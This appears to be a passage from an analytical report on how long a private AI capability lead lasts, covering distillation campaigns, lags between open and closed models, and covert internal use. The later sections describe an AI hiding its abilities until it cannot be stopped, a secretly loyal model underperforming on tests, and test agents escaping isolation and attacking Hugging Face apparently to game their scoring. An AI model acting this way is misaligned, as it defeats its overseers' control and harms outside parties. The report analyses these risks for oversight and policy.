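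Distillation takes a lot of data, though much less than training a model from scratch. Epoch says about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1. It also estimates that MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion tokens from 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. At that rate, collecting 4 billion tokens would take about 520,000 exchanges.

Outsiders get far less training data from a model that stays private. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from its unreleased model. Even if each ran to 20,000 tokens, together they would supply less than half a percent of that amount, without the reasoning that led to them. Distillation therefore poses little threat to an owner who never gives outsiders access to a model.

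Smaller students are also less capable. The table shows R1 and three of the models distilled from it. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
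| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation saves more computing power when the student model has less to learn. Epoch found savings of more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test, but guesses that distilling a broad range of abilities would take only several times less computing power. It doubts that this saving can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. A private advantage in one narrow field is therefore easier to copy by distillation than general ability, if the rival has access to the leading model's outputs.

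### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with later ones from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
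|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. All the figures in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and cites distillation when it argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But other developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them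 to Moonshot. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that sought the reasoning traces of its Gemini models. Large campaigns therefore probably took place, but the counts do not show how much they contributed to the resulting models.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. If exchanges are as long as MiniMax's seem to have been, a 99% cut would leave a campaign of Zhipu's size with 34,000 exchanges, far fewer than the 520,000 needed to distill R1. A campaign of Alibaba's size would still have 1.5 million, though these might be less useful than the number suggests, because a stronger teacher model may take more data to copy and hidden reasoning makes each exchange less useful.

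CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue from distillers and expects to keep countering their attempts indefinitely. Anthropic had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round its new defences.

Distillers may have switched to training on a different model's outputs. Late in October The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published technical evidence for this.

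### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The table compares these results with other estimates.

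| Followers and leaders | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, estimate of October 2025 | General | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months | AISI |
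| Open and closed models, 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, estimate of October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out, all of these lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present ability. A sudden jump by the leader makes the difference between the two times large. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had just scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would need to gain nine points. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the jump in cyber ability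 that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

The security expert Alex Stamos guessed that open models would catch up with Mythos Preview in about six months, but they probably did not. In mid-October, six months after Mythos Preview was announced, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index was GLM-5.3. It had been released by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. If Epoch measured GLM-5.3's lag from its release date, the model had reached a level that closed models passed no later than February, before the April announcement of Mythos Preview.

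Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the release as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Epoch's October estimate still falls within Amodei's range.

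A model may also get high scores long before it is useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue.

These lags can understate how long a private advantage lasts, because they start when the leader releases a model and leave out the time when only its developer had it. They can also overstate it, because they end when anyone can download an equivalent, and another closed developer may catch up well before that.

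### Restricted release: Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but restricted access to it. A few customers had the model before the announcement in April, and Project Glasswing then gave access for defensive work to organisations including Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Google, which also develops frontier models. Everyone else learned what the model could do but could not collect its outputs.

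Restricting access to a model delays copying, because distillers move quickly once a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill the cyber abilities of Fable 5, the version on general sale, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it turned to weaker models, an older Claude and one from another company. US government evaluators still rated GLM-5.3, the model Zhipu was developing, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

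Glasswing would have left an owner who wanted to exploit software flaws with fewer of them to use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos.

Published fixes can also help followers use a leader's discoveries, even if they couldn't make those discoveries themselves. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

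OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra less, releasing the model widely but keeping its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. This made those abilities harder to copy but left Astra's other outputs open to any customer. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did train on those outputs, the restriction did not protect Astra's other abilities.

### Copying or parallel development

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, although an earlier Epoch estimate put Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend. Sixteen days is too little time to train such a model. Even if OpenAI had heard of Mythos Preview on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got it, it would have had only 58 days. OpenAI may have hurried the last stages of its work because of the news, but it must have been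 close already.

How much an owner gains from secrecy depends on the difference between I, the number of months a rival would need to match the capability on its own, and C, the number it would need after learning of it. If the owner reveals the capability after d months, the lead lasts I or d + C months, whichever is shorter. The table assumes that C is four, as in the case of o1 and R1.

| Time the rival would need on its own | Lead if the owner reveals the capability at once | Lead if the owner keeps it secret | Gain from secrecy |
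|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 24 months | 20 months |

In the second row, the owner loses nothing by revealing the capability after two months, because the rival would match it in the sixth month anyway. Secrecy helps most when the owner has found something nobody else is looking for. If several companies are scaling up similar models, the lead lasts only until the closest of them catches up, and that company is probably not far behind.

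However, the owner rarely knows I, and the four-month figure is also uncertain. A rival allowed to collect the model's outputs may need less time than one that has only read an announcement.

### Why a leader may stay ahead anyway

A follower that matches last winter's best model has not necessarily caught up with the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens as chips and training methods improve, so that each dollar buys a more capable model. They distinguish two effects:

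- *The access effect.* A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- *The performance effect.* A given budget buys a better model, so the developer with the largest budget also moves ahead.

Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year and the follower has a tenth of the leader's budget. The follower will reach the leader's present level in log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. If distillation cuts the follower's costs to a fifth, the remaining twofold disadvantage takes about seven and a half months to make up. The leader will have advanced by the same amount by then, so the follower can eventually match every model the leader makes but never catch up.

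Pilz and colleagues describe three conditions that change how much this remaining edge is worth. If a new ability appears suddenly once models reach a certain level, the leader may briefly have a monopoly. If better performance stops being useful, as happened with reading handwritten digits, followers catch up and the edge disappears. In a zero-sum contest, such as fast trading or a lawsuit, even a small edge can win most of the prize.

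Their basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and that people use only models they trained themselves. Distillation breaks the last assumption and helps followers. The other two probably understate the leader's advantage, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods private. Anthropic's paper *2028* argues that more computing power also helps developers find better algorithms, and that models will increasingly help to build their successors. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

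If rivals catch up mainly by copying, an owner should guard the model's outputs and method most closely, and can gain months by hiding the capability. If rivals are developing the same capability in parallel, hiding it gains little. Persistence in the timing model is then low whatever the owner does, which favours early use. If the leader stays ahead because it can spend more, exposing one model harms it less because a better one will follow, so it has more reason to protect its methods and its supply of chips than the secrecy of any single model.

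How long a lead lasts also depends on the kind of influence the owner wants. A trader whose forecasts are slightly better than everyone else's can keep making money after last year's model has become common. But persuasion may have a limit, because a better model adds nothing once a cheap one can write the most convincing letter a particular official could receive.

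## Does using the advantage only inside the company avoid exposure?

A developer that uses a secret model only to improve its own AI does not have to sell anything, publish anything or approach a target. It therefore seems to escape the argument that use destroys the advantage. The case for covert growth of this kind has three premises:

1. *AI research touches no outsider.* The model writes code, runs experiments and helps to train its successor on the company's own computers.
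2. *The lead therefore grows unseen.* Each model speeds up work on the next, and rivals who do not know this have no reason to respond.
3. *The holder acts openly only when opposition is too late.* By then it is so far ahead that exposure no longer matters.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version in which the plotter is an AI. It hides its abilities during a covert preparation phase and acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom's safeguards therefore apply to the AI, and developers can confine it, shape its goals and fit tripwires that shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous activity.

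In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects a company's leaders to hide an AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, partly because they fear a public backlash or a shutdown, while they use it to automate their research. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was safe. He suggests that companies publish their best internal test scores once their models pass a set level, let at least ten thousand outside researchers study every model in internal use, and explain publicly why they think the work is safe.

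Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how people could use such a lead to seize power. Once AI can do the research, fewer people at a company need access to its best models, and a chief executive could demand to use them without monitoring. A model secretly loyal to a few people could also do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it. Forethought recommends that companies log and review internal use, require several people to approve access to unrestricted models, and share their capabilities with several independent groups. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

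The third premise, that opposition would come too late, depends partly on how much governments have already handed over to AI, as well as on the size of the lead. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three work only if the armed forces have already deployed autonomous weapons. The fourth is a rapid, secret build-up of new weapons, which would need factories and materials as well as designs. Forethought also assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, which was far beyond the models of April 2025.

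### Whether the lead grows

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's part in a developer's own research. Its index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). At level 4 the AI "leads", which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

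The index has an obvious weakness because Claude did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Even an accurate rating would not show how much faster the research goes. Suppose the index measures shares of working time. If the tasks Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If, in addition, the roughly 64% on which Claude collaborates took half as long, research would go about 2.4 times as fast.

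People also slow the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic have worked more hours than humans since March 2026, but spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

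Anthropic's estimate of the overall effect is more modest than its automation figures might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. An earlier Anthropic assessment relied partly on a staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommended that the survey use a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

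In November METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't contradict the August estimate, because METR's year-on-year comparison also includes any speed-up from more computing power or staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said it was hard to tell exactly how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further.

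A lead would be most dangerous if AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. In their basic model, efficiency keeps accelerating on its own if:

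a + b·c > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

- *a:* the change in the rate of new improvements when existing efficiency rises. It is low if each discovery makes the next one harder to find.
- *b:* the change in the rate of new improvements when AI becomes more capable.
- *c:* the change in AI capability when efficiency rises.

To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on an index compiled by Epoch AI. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising.

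Their other figures imply that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, the doubling would nearly double productivity, which is about what it takes to keep up the pace as discoveries get harder. If each point raises it by 9%, productivity rises by nearly half, and more researchers and computing power have to make up the difference. These estimates are uncertain, partly because companies publish no data on how much they spend running AI for their own research.

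A developer can extend its lead without reaching this threshold. Suppose it starts four months ahead and its better model lets it work 20% faster than its closest rival. After a year, it will be ahead by 6.4 months of the rival's progress. But if the rival's own models speed up its work just as much, the lead will stay at four months. OpenAI is also automating its research, so at least one of Anthropic's rivals is getting this kind of help.

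A company's growing lead may also be in the wrong skills. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve quickly at AI research without becoming much better at other economically valuable work. The company's AI could then be extraordinary at programming but fairly ordinary at forecasting or giving political advice.

### Whether a company can afford not to sell

Growing in secret costs money, because a developer has to pay for chips and electricity before it gains anything from its lead. It can get that money by selling access to its models, using them to earn profits directly, or raising funds from investors.

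Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best choice depends on competition. A company with a long lead can sell its model at a high price. If several companies have equally good models, they do better selling products built on them. A company with a narrow lead, which Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, might keep its best model and use it to build products that customers with older models cannot match. This would probably destroy much of its income from selling access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

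Trading gives a company a stronger reason to keep a model for itself, because a forecast loses value when others have it too. In the earlier one-round example, ten traders with the same information together made little more than half of what one would make alone. A developer that sold its forecasting model to ten funds could collect no more than that smaller total in fees.

Trading profits would have to be enormous to replace sales. The German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, citing the company's prospectus. Jane Street's options strategy in India earned about $1 billion in all of 2023. Trading would not have to replace all of Anthropic's revenue, since some of it covers costs, but the company would still need many strategies the size of Jane Street's, and each would move prices against it. For now, Anthropic sells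 to traders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names Jump Trading and the hedge fund Balyasny as users of Claude Fable 5.2.

Investors could pay for a period without sales. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 14 months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But a listed company has to report its results, so shareholders would notice within months if sales collapsed or a large profit appeared from an unexplained source.

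Selling the second-best model and keeping the best for internal use costs the company less, because it gives up only the extra revenue the best model would have brought. This works while the second-best model can compete with what rivals sell, but business customers can move quickly. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, among American firms that use the payments company Ramp, many of them technology firms, the share paying for Claude rose from about 20% at the start of 2026 to 44.8% by late November, passing OpenAI's share in April. A developer with a large lead can therefore hide its best model and still compete, while one with a small lead risks losing the customers who pay for its research.

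### Whether internal use stays internal

Some AI research needs outsiders. Kokotajlo notes that a company could hardly hide a system that had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. Automation can also change what outsiders see, such as whom the company hires. Business Today reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%.

In 2026, several internal systems also reached outsiders without their developers intending it. In the best-documented case, in July, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test would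 score them.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI links the attack to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack on 16 July; detailed reports appear on 26 August |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during faulty tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September |
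| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot despite network restrictions | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The dates for Anthropic come from an Anadolu Agency report, and those for the last two incidents from the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

Hugging Face, the victim, publicly disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Anthropic's breaches took longer to become public, in at least one case about three months or more.

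Exposure also slowed the research. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that one pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach.

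None of these companies was trying to hide a programme, and one that was might isolate its agents better. But with so many agents, accidents are hard to rule out. Anthropic had around 30,000 at work at any time in August, and an automatic monitor checked their actions before they took them. According to Raj, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. If it missed only one in a thousand of the actions it should have stopped, about 21 would have got through. Many of these might have been harmless or have affected only Anthropic's own computers, but a single one that reached another company could start an investigation.

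A secret project would also have fewer people to catch such mistakes. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and a person reviews about 50 of them. Executives who hid a project from most of their staff would have to spend their own time reading the most serious cases, trust another AI to judge them, which would make an accident more likely, or run fewer agents, which would slow the growth of their lead.

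### What outsiders are entitled to see

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. At that time, no American state had a law on the subject. California and New York have since passed laws that cover internal use, and the European Union's AI Act may cover it too. The table draws mainly on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which examines the rules as they stood in January.

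| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential summary of catastrophic risks every quarter | The same | A general description of safety procedures; detailed reports only for models placed on the market |
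| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report at any stage of a model's life |
| Register of developers | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Not covered in the comparison |

In both states, the quarterly summaries go to officials, not the public, so a developer could comply without telling competitors or customers anything about a secret model. The summaries also concern catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of a model. A model that was merely very good at forecasting grain harvests or persuading legislators might never appear in them.

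Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that matter for covert growth. The first is scope. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. In Europe, the law covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal ones, though the boundaries are untested. It exempts systems built only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think AI used to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for that exemption.

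The second gap arises because internal models can change from day to day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. If it treats each change as minor, officials may not learn about any of them until the next quarterly summary.

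Officials also have no independent way to find out which internal models exist. They receive summaries without the test data behind them, and neither state law gives them a way to verify what a company says. New York's register will list the companies to ask, but not their models. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know the model existed. California partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report concerns, but only those whose work includes managing the risk of serious incidents.

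Outside evaluators could see more than the law requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give them access to systems, processes and data comparable to that of its employees. They are meant to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the automation index. In early November, McCandlish still described them as part of a commitment, and METR's analysis that month was a separate project.

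That analysis shows how outsiders can learn about a capability without the public learning the method. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, but removed a good deal from the published version. McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check.

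These arrangements depend on the company's cooperation. Even an evaluator with the same access as an ordinary employee might not know about a model that a few executives kept secret.
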